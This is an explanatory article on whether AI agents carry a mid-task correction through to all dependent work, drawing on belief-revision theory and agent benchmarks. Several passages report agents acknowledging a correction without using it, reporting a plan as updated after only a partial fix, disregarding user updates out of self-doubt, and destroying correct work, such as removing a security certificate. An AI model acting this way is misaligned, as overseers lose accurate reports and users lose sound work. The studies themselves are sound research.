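# Whether AI agents carry a mid-task correction through to everything that depended on the mistake

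## What does it take for a correction to reach everything that depended on the mistake?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, sometimes for hours, using tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or an email account, and producing files, messages and other results. Partway through, the overseer (the person supervising the work, or a system acting for that person) may notice that the agent has been relying on something false and send a correction. By then the agent has usually based other work on the mistake, such as calculations, choices between options and perhaps messages to other people. Propagation is the revision of all the work that the correction should change, and agents often leave much of that work unrevised.

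Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass of the loop, the model reads some text and writes either more text or a request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model's context is all the text it can read at a given moment, including instructions, the overseer's messages, tool results, and its own earlier output. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and this can become part of the context for later steps.

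When a long task fills the context, the software may ask the model for a summary and continue mainly from that, which Anthropic calls compaction. The agent may also keep notes in a file and reload them later. Either way, a claim from early in the task can remain after the reasons for it are gone, which makes it harder to see what the claim was based on.

A premise is a claim that the agent relies on in later steps, and a dependent is any conclusion, plan step, file or action based on it.

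### A worked example

An overseer asks an agent to plan an event for 200 people. The agent collects prices, draws up a budget of $14,900 and emails a booking to hall A, which holds 220. Then the overseer writes that attendance will be 260.

| | Plan for 200 | Local patch | Full revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catering, $40 a head | $8,000 | $10,400 | $10,400 |
| Hall | A, $3,000 | A, $3,000 | B, $4,500 |
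| 50-seat buses, $600 each | four, $2,400 | four, $2,400 | six, $3,600 |
| Speaker travel | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total | $14,900 | $17,300 | $20,000 |
| Booking with hall A | sent | still stands | agent cancels it |

The overseer has changed one number, the headcount, which affects each part of the plan differently. Catering scales with the headcount, so the agent only has to multiply again. The number of buses has to be rounded up, so 260 people, who would fill 5.2 buses, need six. Hall A works only for attendance up to 220, so the agent has to find another hall. If the overseer had said 215, the agent should have checked hall A and kept it, because a choice that depends on a premise doesn't always have to change when the premise does. Speaker travel doesn't depend on attendance and should stay as it is.

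The total is the line most likely to mislead an overseer. It depends on the headcount only through the lines above it, and $17,300 is the correct sum of the patched column, so checking the arithmetic will reveal no error.

Rosen and Rosen (2026) describe a less tidy case in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, a position paper from the company ThruWire. A system has drafted a memo on expanding telehealth when a new constraint requires the policy to be budget-neutral in its first year. In their view, the system should revise its criteria for ranking the options, then rebuild the implementation plan and the recommendation, and only then the memo. It should leave the evidence on how much patients use telehealth unchanged. Editing the memo directly would be quicker, but the plan behind it would still follow the old criteria. In both examples, everyone can agree on what should change.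 Theories of rational revision deal with the harder cases, where more than one belief could be given up.

### What an agent may do with the correction

The possible outcomes, in terms of the event, are these:

- The agent ignores the correction. It goes on planning for 200 and the total stays at $14,900.
- The agent acknowledges the correction but does not use it. It replies that attendance is now 260, or writes that in a note, and keeps calculating with 200.
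- The agent makes a local patch, fixing the item that the correction most obviously touches and perhaps its nearest neighbors. Catering rises, and 260 guests now have a hall for 220 and bus seats for 200.
- The agent carries out a full revision, at $20,000, and cancels the booking.
- The agent over-revises: it changes or discards work that did not depend on the headcount, for instance by rebooking the speakers' travel.
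- The agent restarts from scratch, dropping the whole plan and beginning again with 260.

After a local patch, hall A and the four buses are stale conclusions, meaning they are still in use although the premise they depended on is gone. An agent can also make both kinds of error at once, leaving the buses stale while needlessly rebooking the speakers, so a tester has to count missed changes and needless ones separately.

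Most of these outcomes turn up in realistic work. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agent systems 11 long professional projects in which new materials and client feedback kept arriving. In a financial due-diligence project, the client corrected a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). One system acknowledged the correction without using it, entering the new figure in the workbook's change note but leaving the old one in the schedule that fed the calculation. In an audit project, another system made only a local patch. It revised its summary and list of issues to say that nobody had verified whether the records were complete, but left its detailed workpaper describing the sample as complete.

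In the same audit, all seven systems met the four criteria that dealt directly with the reviewers' comments, but only four passed the associated check on propagation, and one passed the check on whether the point could be traced across the files. A grader who had looked only at the items in the comments would have passed every system. These are single checks in one project, too few to rank the systems.

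Programming agents show a similar gap. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents built the newly requested behavior on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. When an agent failed and then fixed a single requirement after feedback, 20.9% of those fixes still left another stated requirement unmet.

Restarting a task removes anything stale from the plan, but it also discards completed work. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) tested this tradeoff on simulated tasks, including event planning, in which agents received a change of instructions that contradicted something they had already done. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5. Agents that ignored the change averaged 1.99, and agents that added it to their instructions and carried on averaged 2.78. Undoing the work back to the first conflicting action scored 3.07 and a full restart scored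 3.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. Restarting discarded 11.41 completed actions per run, compared with 0.78 for undoing. Every change in the test conflicted with a past action, so the results probably overstate the advantage of undoing over carrying on.

A restart also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In the event plan, the email to hall A has already been sent, and an agent that starts again with an empty context may not know that it sent one.

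Revising more is not always safer either. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) blamed agents' finished work for problems it had not caused. The agents then damaged correct work in up to 60.06% of runs, depending on the model. In one case, an agent recognized that removing a website's security certificate would cut off secure connections, and removed it anyway. The event example assumes that attendance really is 260, but a real agent has to judge whether a correction is true as well as how much of the work it affects.

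### Where the dependents sit

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into the context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the world, which the agent has changed and can only partly restore. Tracing a correction requires finer categories, because an agent finds and fixes different kinds of things that depended on the mistake in different ways.

The nearest ones are in the reasoning text, such as "200 people, so hall A is big enough." An agent ordinarily cannot erase a line like that from its own context. It can write a replacement, but the old line stays where the agent can read it. Software could cut the context back to the moment before the agent chose hall A, but this would also remove anything useful the agent learned afterwards, such as the quote for speaker travel.

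The plan and the files are easier to rewrite but also easier to miss. The headcount may have gone into a budget spreadsheet, a draft invitation, a seating chart and an order form for the caterer. The agent can edit all of them, but it has to know they exist and open each one, and some may have dropped out of its context hours ago.

A correction also has to reach saved memory, which includes the notes, summaries and standing instructions that the agent will load in a later session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents with outdated lines in their instruction files. In two of three cases, the agents followed the outdated line. In the third, they found the right file within two calls and never turned to the old location. A stale line did harm only when the task led the agent to the thing it described, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding,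 Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that systems mostly replace the fact itself and rarely re-examine the summaries, skills and commitments that came from it.

The last group is actions in the world, which rewriting can't fix. Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it would take to undo them. Reading a web page changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. If an agent created a file, it can delete it. An email or a booking can't be exactly reversed, but the agent can make things acceptable by sending a correction or by cancelling the booking for a fee. For a settled payment, there may be no remedy.

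The further action is a compensating action, an idea from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces it to a proposal named Sagas, which splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each an operation that can undo its side effects. For the event, the compensating action is a message to hall A cancelling the booking. The $20,000 does not include any fee hall A might charge for this. The order also matters, because an agent that cancels hall A before hall B has confirmed may end up with no hall. Few systems help with any of this. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of their 435 works, and that count includes systems that only restore a stored fact, which is easier.

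### How a correction can arrive

A correction usually reaches an agent as a message. *Steering and queueing*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes how this works for agents built on its Copilot assistant. A developer can have the message delivered immediately, which inserts it into the conversation before the next call to the model. If the agent has already committed to using a tool, however, that action finishes first. An overseer who types "260, not 200" just as the agent is emailing hall A will be too late to stop that email. By default, the message waits in a queue until the agent finishes its current turn, and by then the agent may have completed the entire plan for 200.

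A message adds text and removes none. The model now reads one line with 260 in it alongside everything it wrote about 200.

Alternatively, the overseer can edit what the agent has written, changing 200 to 260 in the chain of thought or the plan, so that the model reads the new figure as its own. This removes the false premise from one place, but later sentences saying hall A is big enough remain unless the overseer deletes them too. Editing a structured plan can be more orderly. *CohortFlow* (2026) describes an agent that assembles groups of patients for clinical research from a written specification. A language model works out which requirements a correction adds, removes or modifies. The software processes only those and merges them into the specification, leaving the other requirements and their identifiers unchanged.

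The remaining methods alter the model's activations or its weights. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes a particular text. A researcher can alter them mid-computation to push the model toward treating something as true, without changing the stored model. Weights are the numbers the network learned in training, and they determine how it turns input into output. Editing the weights affects every later conversation, so it would be a poor way to correct the headcount for one event.

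Editing a model's weights is better suited to lasting facts. If the owners of hall A enlarge it to hold 300 people and a developer writes the new capacity into the weights, the model should also change its answer about which halls can take 250. Researchers call this a ripple effect, meaning a change that one edited fact should cause in other facts that follow from it. The developer has no list of these other facts, and as Ding and colleagues point out, nobody can delete a fact from the weights as they would drop a row from a database. Editing activations or weights also doesn't change a spreadsheet or a booking, so the agent still has to correct those itself.

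### Why oversight depends on propagation

A correction usually names one premise. If the agent fixes only that premise, the overseer has to find everything that depended on it, which means repeating much of the work they delegated. They may not realize they need to, because an agent might reply "Updated for 260 guests" whether it revised everything that depended on the guest count or only the count itself.

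The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to intervene in its operation or stop it (*Article 14*, European Commission text). These powers work on what the overseer can see, so overriding the headcount does not also override the choice of hall based on it.

Overseers also see less of an agent's work as they come to trust it. In Anthropic's usage figures for its coding agent Claude Code, which appear in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users approve fewer actions one by one than new users do but interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. They have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, so when they do step in, more of the work done since the mistake is unreviewed.

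## What should be given up when a premise is withdrawn?

Suppose the overseer of an event plan writes "hall A won't be big enough" and gives no reason. The agent chose hall A because it believed that 200 people would attend and that the hall could hold 200. The agent must now give up at least one of these beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which. If the headcount is wrong, theacatering and the buses have to change as well as the hall, whereas if the agent only misread the hall's capacity, it just has to change the hall.

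Philosophers and computer scientists study choices like this under the name "belief revision". The dominant theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose 1985 paper it comes from. It sets conditions that a rational agent's beliefs should meet after a change.

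### The AGM theory

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains all its own logical consequences. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is everything that follows logically from K. No real agent could write down such a set. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading it as what the agent is committed to believing. On that reading, an agent that accepts an attendance of 260 and a capacity of 220 for hall A is committed to believing that the hall is too small, even if it never draws that conclusion.

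There are three ways to change K, where *a* can be any sentence:

- Expansion adds *a* and removes nothing: K + a = Cn(K ∪ {a}). If *a* contradicts K, the result is inconsistent.
- Contraction, written K ÷ a, removes *a* and enough other beliefs that *a* no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, written K * a, adds *a* and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K * a = (K ÷ ¬a) + a, where ¬a means "not *a*". The agent first gives up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply *a* is false, and then adds *a*. Adding *a* involves no choice, so all the difficulty is in the contraction.

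Revision has six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * a = Cn(K * a) | The revised set contains all its own consequences |
| Success | a ∈ K * a | The agent accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K * a ⊆ K + a | It adds nothing beyond what the new information and its old beliefs imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬a ∉ K, then K * a = K + a | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
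| Consistency | K * a is consistent if *a* is | The agent doesn't end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | If *a* and *b* are logically equivalent, K * a = K * b | Rewording the information makes no difference |

Contraction has six postulates of its own, most of them similar to these. Its success postulate requires that *a* is gone afterwards, unless *a* is a truth of logic. The exception is recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ a) + a, which requires that if the agent removes *a* and then puts it back, every belief it had before returns. This is meant to stop the agent from giving up more than it must.

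Recovery is also the most disputed of the postulates, and one of the standard counterexamples closely resembles a correction. A reader believes a book's claim that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend points out that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

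The postulates leave the agent some freedom. To contract K by *a*, the agent takes the largest subsets of K that don't imply *a*, called remainders, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that the selected ones share. Gärdenfors proposed basing the choice on epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. Laws of nature, for example, usually rank above single observations because they explain more. Unless *a* is a truth of logic, a belief *b* in K remains after contraction by *a* exactly when "*a* or *b*" is more entrenched than *a*, written *a* < (*a* ∨ *b*).

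This gives a sensible answer when the overseer complains about hall A without explaining why. A venue's published capacity is probably better entrenched than a provisional headcount, so the agent should doubt the headcount first. But somebody has to supply the ranking, and Almeida and Casals (2026) complain in their survey, *From Doyle to AGM*, that AGM offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. They also note that AGM's operations are intractable in the worst case, so large systems have to approximate them.

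### A conclusion that outlives its premise

Now the overseer says that the headcount itself is unfounded but hasn't yet given a new number. The agent had believed *p* ("200 attend") and *p* → *q* ("if 200 attend, hall A suffices"), and from these it had derived *q* ("hall A suffices").

In AGM, the agent's belief set Cn({p, p → q}) is the same set as Cn({p, q}), so nothing in it marks *q* as derived. If *p* and *q* are the only basic statements, contracting by *p* leaves two remainders. One contains *q* and its consequences, and the other contains p ↔ q ("hall A suffices if and only if 200 attend") and its consequences. The agent may select either, or select both and keep what they share, which is p → q and its consequences.

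| What the agent keeps | Does hall A suffice? | And once the agent learns that attendance isn't 200? |
|---|---|---|
| q | yes | yes |
| p ↔ q | open | no |
| p → q | open | open |

All three results satisfy the postulates, so an agent in the top row has a stale conclusion without having broken any rule. Whether it ends up there depends on entrenchment, or how firmly it holds each sentence. The sentence p ∨ q amounts to "if 200 don't attend, hall A suffices anyway", and p ∨ ¬q amounts to "if 200 don't attend, hall A doesn't suffice". The agent keeps q only if it holds p ∨ q more firmly than p ∨ ¬q. The middle row isn't a safe default either, since an agent there would reject hall A for an audience of 150.

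Consistency does rule out some stale conclusions. If the agent still believes that hall A holds 220 and learns that 260 people will come, it can't consistently keep both beliefs and *q*. This check fails when the belief that would expose the conflict is missing, for instance because a summary of the earlier work kept "hall A suffices" and left out the capacity.

Sven Ove Hansson and others developed a variant of AGM that works on a belief base, a set of sentences that the agent holds in their own right. The base need not include everything that follows from it. The agent believes those consequences too, but only as long as they follow. The event agent's base is {p, p → q}. Removing *p* leaves {p → q}, from which *q* doesn't follow, so the agent must also give up *q*, which AGM would let it keep. If the new headcount turns out to be 215, the agent can derive *q* again from the hall's capacity.

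The protection depends on what the agent put in the base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob believes she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. An event agent that has written "hall A suffices" in its notes as a separate item is in Abe's position. Its base is {p, q, p → q}, and removing *p* leaves *q*, the conclusion about the hall, in place. Summarizing a long context can therefore turn a conclusion into a premise without anyone intending it.

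Belief bases also better represent a context that contains a correction. After the overseer's message, the context contains both 200 and 260. A logically closed belief set with both figures would contain every statement, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so it would be identical to every other inconsistent set. A base can hold both figures and still be repaired. Theorists distinguish internal revision, which removes the old belief before adding the new one, from external revision, which adds the new belief before removing the old one. A correction sent as a message completes only the first step of an external revision, so the agent still has to remove the old belief.

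AGM also lets an agent give up too much. When new information contradicts the agent's beliefs, the postulates allow it to discard all of them and keep only the new information and its consequences. If the event agent did this, it would forget the price of speaker travel because the headcount was wrong. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed additional conditions that divide the beliefs into parts with no shared vocabulary and change only the relevant parts. Those conditions would protect the travel costs, but not every belief that is independent of the mistake, since two beliefs about the headcount can share vocabulary without either depending on the other.

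### Should an agent keep track of its reasons?

The choice between keeping *q* and dropping it reflects an older disagreement between foundations and coherence theories of belief. In foundations theories, an agent should hold a derived belief only while it has a reason for it, whereas in coherence theories the belief's origin doesn't matter as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) sets out both sides and defends the use of reasons. Jon Doyle had a stake in the question because he had built an early truth maintenance system, a program for recording reasons that a later section describes.

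According to foundations theory, every derived belief needs at least one noncircular argument from basic beliefs. If the agent loses one argument but has another, it keeps the belief. If the venue's manager had separately confirmed that hall A could take the event whatever the turnout, the agent would keep *q* after giving up *p*. Without that confirmation, its only ground for *q* is a headcount it no longer accepts, so continuing to rely on *q* would mean continuing to rely on that headcount. The agent also couldn't explain to the overseer why it still wants hall A.

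The case for the coherence view starts with the limits of memory. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman drew on experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs and often kept a belief after its original evidence had been discredited. He thought that because memory is limited, people should store important conclusions without the steps that led to them. But someone who has forgotten the steps can't tell when one of them turns out to be wrong. Harman's principle of conservatism is that people may keep a belief until they have a special reason to stop. Otherwise they would have to abandon most of what they know. An agent working from a summary is in a similar position. If its notes list speaker travel at $1,500 with no source, a strict foundations theorist would tell it to drop the figure, and the plan would lose a line that was sound.

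*The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 2011), an essay first published in 1990, adds that keeping track of sources is "intellectually extremely costly" and seldom useful, because people seldom withdraw a justification. Doyle quotes this argument. The essay also argues that an entrenchment ranking can do much of what recorded reasons do. For example, someone may believe that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, a suitable ranking removes the belief about the hat along with the belief about the rain. If he would wear it anyway, a different ranking keeps the belief about the hat. Rankings can handle the hall example in the same way.

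Doyle answers that whether people remember their reasons has little bearing on how to build a useful machine. He calculates that when reasons are simple (a conclusion holds whenever certain other beliefs hold), updating takes at worst time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Revising with a fixed entrenchment ranking can take exponential time. A ranking that captured all the reasons would also have to change whenever the agent drew a new inference, so maintaining it would take at least as much work as maintaining the reasons themselves. When reasons include exceptions ("unless something else is believed"), Doyle's own method can take exponential time too.

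He also shows that a system of reasons can accommodate Harman's conservatism. The designer gives each belief a default reason, which holds unless someone has directly challenged that belief. This answers the charge that foundations theories can't be conservative, but it would keep hall A in the event plan, because the overseer challenged the headcount and nobody directly challenged the hall.

The case for recording reasons seems stronger for an agent in the middle of a task. The agent has often written down its steps already, and Gärdenfors's assumption that justifications are rarely withdrawn fails whenever an overseer is there to correct the agent. Harman's argument is stronger for memory that lasts for months, where the original reasons may be impossible to recover and most of the conclusions are fine.

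Coherence can also require giving up beliefs that could logically be kept. Hansson's *Coherentist Contraction* requires, at a minimum, that a coherent set of beliefs stay coherent after something is removed. His example is a man who believes that he posted a letter and that a colleague in Buenos Aires has read it. If he gives up the belief that he posted it, it's still logically possible that the colleague has read it, but believing so no longer makes much sense. A coherence theorist can object to keeping that belief without asking which of the two the man formed first. For similar reasons, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against equating belief bases with foundations theories and closed sets with coherence theories.

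### Wrong all along, or changed since?

The correction "260, not 200" could mean that 260 people had registered from the start and the agent misread the list, or that 200 was right last week and another 60 have signed up since. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), call the first case revision, which brings in new information about a world that has stayed the same. They call the second update, which brings beliefs in line with a world that has changed. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to fit updates.

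Their best-known example concerns a table with either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. Someone who is told that there is a book on the table can conclude that there is no magazine. Someone who is told that a book has just been put there can't, because the magazine may have been there already. Similarly, suppose the agent knows that the client has reserved either hall A or hall B, but not both. If the client writes "it's hall B", the agent can disregard hall A. If the client writes "I've just reserved hall B", there may now be two reservations, and the agent has to check whether one needs cancelling.

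For the headcount, both readings lead to the same new plan but have different implications for work already done. If the agent misread the list, its earlier budget was already wrong when sent, and the agent should tell anyone who relied on it. Any other figures it took from the list are also suspect. If 60 people have signed up since, last week's budget was correct at the time, so the agent should issue a new one and leave the old one unchanged in the records.

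Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested keeping the two apart by attaching a time to each belief. The agent would store "200 registered as of Monday" and could later add "260 registered as of Friday" without contradicting itself. A correction to Monday's figure would replace the Monday entry. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) argues that their account of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. A simpler problem for the event agent is that the overseer's message may not show which kind of change it is. If the difference matters, the agent has to look at the list or ask.

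In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed a rule for successive corrections. If later information contradicts earlier information, the result should be the same as if the earlier information had never arrived. In symbols, if *b* implies ¬*a*, then (*K* * *a*) * *b* = *K* * *b*. An overseer who writes "260" and then "sorry, 240" should get the plan that "240" alone would have produced. The rule is attractive for beliefs, although theorists still disagree about how repeated revision should work. It can't hold for actions in the same way, because the second message doesn't reverse a deposit the agent paid after the first.

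### Must the agent accept the correction?

The success postulate, a ∈ K * a, requires the agent to accept whatever it is told. This is reasonable when the overseer knows more than the agent, but not when the overseer has typed 2,600 instead of 260. Success is the most controversial of the revision postulates. Theories that drop it are called theories of non-prioritized revision, because they don't automatically give new information priority over old beliefs.

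In one version, semi-revision, the agent adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of its older beliefs, whichever have less value. Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects anything inconsistent with it. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts only sentences it considers credible. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of a message. For example, if the overseer writes that attendance is 260 and that hall A has closed, but the hall's booking page shows it open, the agent could use the new headcount and query the closure.

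These theories describe what the agent ends up believing, and they don't require it to tell anyone. When it rejects a sentence under credibility-limited revision, its beliefs don't change. An overseer who sees only the plan can't tell whether the agent rejected the correction or ignored it, so an agent that is allowed to disagree should also be required to say when it does. Giving in too easily is also a failure, and a later section covers training models to avoid it. Non-prioritized revision adds a separation between deciding whether to accept a correction and working out what follows from it.

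### Can language models meet these standards?

All these theories assume an agent with definite beliefs. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask whether language models have them. Researchers had been treating model editing, the practice of writing new facts into a model's weights, as a form of belief revision. The paper lists 12 open problems with doing so, which concern what the edited model should believe, how to test it, and whether it has beliefs to edit.

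Several of the problems with defining the goal apply to any agent. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear whether it should conclude that both are American or both Canadian. The event agent has the same problem when it is told only that attendance won't be 200. Developers also want a model to accept any belief from a trusted source, however strange, but nobody can list everything that would follow if the moon were made of cheese, so nobody can grade the result. An agent also has to limit how much it checks its beliefs for coherence, because if it checked every consequence of every new fact, it would never get on with its task.

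Other problems with weight edits are less serious for a correction sent as a message. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or conversation, so it is unclear whether the model should accept the claim or resist it. An overseer's message has a sender and a subject. It is also easier to work out what follows from a changed headcount than what would follow if the moon were made of cheese, because there can be an agreed answer for how to revise a worked plan but not for the effects of changing a general fact about the world.

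The doubts about whether models have beliefs at all are harder to set aside. A model trained on text by millions of authors may be simulating many speakers and have no single set of beliefs of its own. Ordinary training also doesn't obviously teach it to revise beliefs. The model learns to predict a fixed body of text and later to satisfy a fixed set of human judgments. Neither task requires it to take in new facts over time and adjust its earlier beliefs to fit them.

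To measure the gap, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the right answer was known exactly. They used Bayesian probability as their standard, because AGM deals only in full belief and most real consequences are matters of degree. Under Bayes' rule, after learning *s* the agent's new probability for any statement *x* is P(s and x) / P(s). (The rule needs P(s) to be above zero, so an agent that was absolutely certain of 200 could never learn otherwise.)

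In the researchers' invented world, some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. To find the probability of an occupation, the Bayesian reference model multiplied the probability that the person attended each school by the share of that school's students who went into the occupation, then added up the results. The researchers trained a language model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world until it had memorized more than 90% of 100,000 facts. Then they edited its weights and compared its answers with the reference model's on 5,000 test cases.

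One edit changed where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but didn't change the occupation. Across all the cases where an edit should have changed a second answer about the same person, the model got the edited fact right 100% of the time and the second answer right 1% of the time. Its answers about other people barely changed.

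But the model was tiny, and the researchers tested only one editing method. They say a larger model might do better. Even before any edit, their model assigned inconsistent probabilities to logically related sentences, so editing didn't cause all of the incoherence. The result shows how badly a model can propagate a change it appears to have learned, but it doesn't measure how often a large agent fails to act on a message.

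*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from the same group, argues that whether incoherence is a fault depends on how the model was trained. A model trained only to predict text doesn't have to be coherent, because the text it imitates isn't. But if a model is also trained to be truthful, its internal states are supposed to be true, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Most current agents have had some training for truthfulness, so by this argument a stale conclusion in their beliefs is an error. The paper also proposes measuring how strongly a model believes a claim by asking whether the claim is true and dividing the probability of a yes by the combined probability of a yes or a no. This measure assumes that the model isn't lying.

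Critics of model editing disagree about whether to replace it, and with what. Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad argued in 2023 that developers shouldn't treat models as editable stores of knowledge, and suggested alternatives such as updating the documents that a model consults. Hase and colleagues reply that people will still need to control individual beliefs in models, so the research should continue with better-defined goals. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) reviews studies in which edits damaged other abilities or amplified social biases. It concludes that direct editing is not an effective or reliable remedy for outdated knowledge, and proposes supplying the new facts in the context instead.

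## Do models use a correction that arrives while they are reasoning?

In the simplest case of propagation, a model is working through one problem when somebody corrects a fact it was given, and it has to reach the answer that follows from the corrected fact. Everything that depended on the mistake is in the chain of thought the model has just written, not in spreadsheets, bookings or saved notes.

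In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models use a correction that arrives while they are reasoning. These models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

### Interrupting a chain of thought

The researchers first let a model finish reasoning about a problem to see how long its reasoning ran. They then kept only the first fraction X of that reasoning, inserted an update, and had the model continue from there. X ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, so the latest updates came when the model had nearly finished.

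Each update had to change the right answer, so a model that ignored it would get the problem wrong. The researchers had GPT-5 alter problems from existing tests, usually changing at least four details of a math problem, and then write an update that reversed the changes. They checked every problem by hand and kept over 80% of GPT-5's versions as they were.

In one altered problem, the 12 best readers in each of four school grades try an escape room, six at a time, and each group takes 45 minutes. That makes 48 students, eight groups and 360 minutes. The update changes the numbers to 10 readers per grade and eight at a time, which makes 40 students, five groups and 225 minutes. A model that has already counted the groups has to count them again. The update also changes the grades from 5–8 to 4–7, which doesn't affect the answer because there are still four grades. In the programming problems,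 some updates changed the rules or the range of a variable, and others corrected the starter code or supplied test cases.

Since every math update restores a published problem, a model might recall the published answer instead of using the update. The researchers checked for this by giving the models the altered problems without any update. The models almost never gave the published answers, so they were evidently solving the altered problems. The update itself could still prompt a model to recall the published answer, but that would make the models look better at using corrections than they are.

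The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, three models with between 8 and 24 billion weights that anyone can download and run. The test requires stopping a model and editing its reasoning, which the companies that sell access to closed models don't allow. The tasks were grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH-500), problems from an American invitational math exam (AIME) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

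### Late corrections and self-doubt

When the update arrived without any explanation, accuracy often fell sharply. Late updates reduced it the most, by up to 60%. Having done more reasoning normally helps a model. When the researchers cut the reasoning off and demanded an immediate answer, accuracy mostly rose the later they did it. But once a premise had changed, the reasoning already done hindered the model.

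One reason models failed to use an update was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and continues with the old version of the problem. In one programming problem about a jury scoring bands, the update raised the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. The model repeated the correction but then objected that "the initial problem statement said" the score was in the old range. The instructions at the start had told it to expect and use updates.

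At the 30% cut, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates. It was more common in math than in programming, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little of it. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of 50 samples. The 80% share may not hold for cuts made latest in the reasoning, where the losses were largest and a model had the most work to redo.

The researchers then added a short note after the update, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. With the note, the model in the jury example recounted the possible scores and concluded that its earlier analysis had to change. The note eliminated the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500. It helped only partly on the AIME and the programming problems, and Qwen3-8B remained especially fragile in programming. A reworded note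 worked about as well, so the exact phrasing doesn't seem to matter.

The note's success suggests that on easier problems the models could already work out what followed from the update and mainly needed to accept it. On harder problems, accepting it wasn't enough. Every update in this test was correct, so a model could never gain by doubting one. The note confirms who sent an update, not whether it is true, so software that added the note to every message would also add it to mistaken ones, such as a message in which the overseer typed 2,600 guests instead of 260.

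The main experiments inserted the update in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where a message from someone else would not normally appear. The researchers also tried ending the reasoning and sending the update as an ordinary user message. This worked slightly less well than inserting the update with the note, but better than inserting it without one, so the largest losses probably overstate how badly these models would handle a normal message from an overseer. The comparison is rough because Qwen3 and Magistral often produced badly formatted output after a user message, and the researchers had to relax their format rules to score it.

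With the note in place, continuing usually took less reasoning than starting over. A model that restarts 90% of the way through its reasoning and then writes a full-length second attempt produces 190% of the original amount. GPT-OSS-20B never used more than 110% on the programming problems, and its accuracy stayed about the same wherever in its reasoning the update arrived.

Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights kept their accuracy on the easier math after a guided update, while the 1.7-billion version lost up to 75% of its accuracy. On the AIME, the larger models lost accuracy too. GPT-OSS-120B still showed self-doubt, despite being six times the size of the main GPT-OSS model. As a rough test of a closed model, the researchers turned off the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and had it write out its reasoning as part of its answer. It also showed self-doubt, but this setup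 left it far below its normal ability.

### The pull of reasoning already written

A reader can spot self-doubt because the model writes it down, but earlier reasoning can also influence an answer without any visible objection to the correction. This influence is easier to test in diffusion language models, because they fill in many positions of a response at once instead of writing from left to right, and software can blank out any part and have the model fill it in again.

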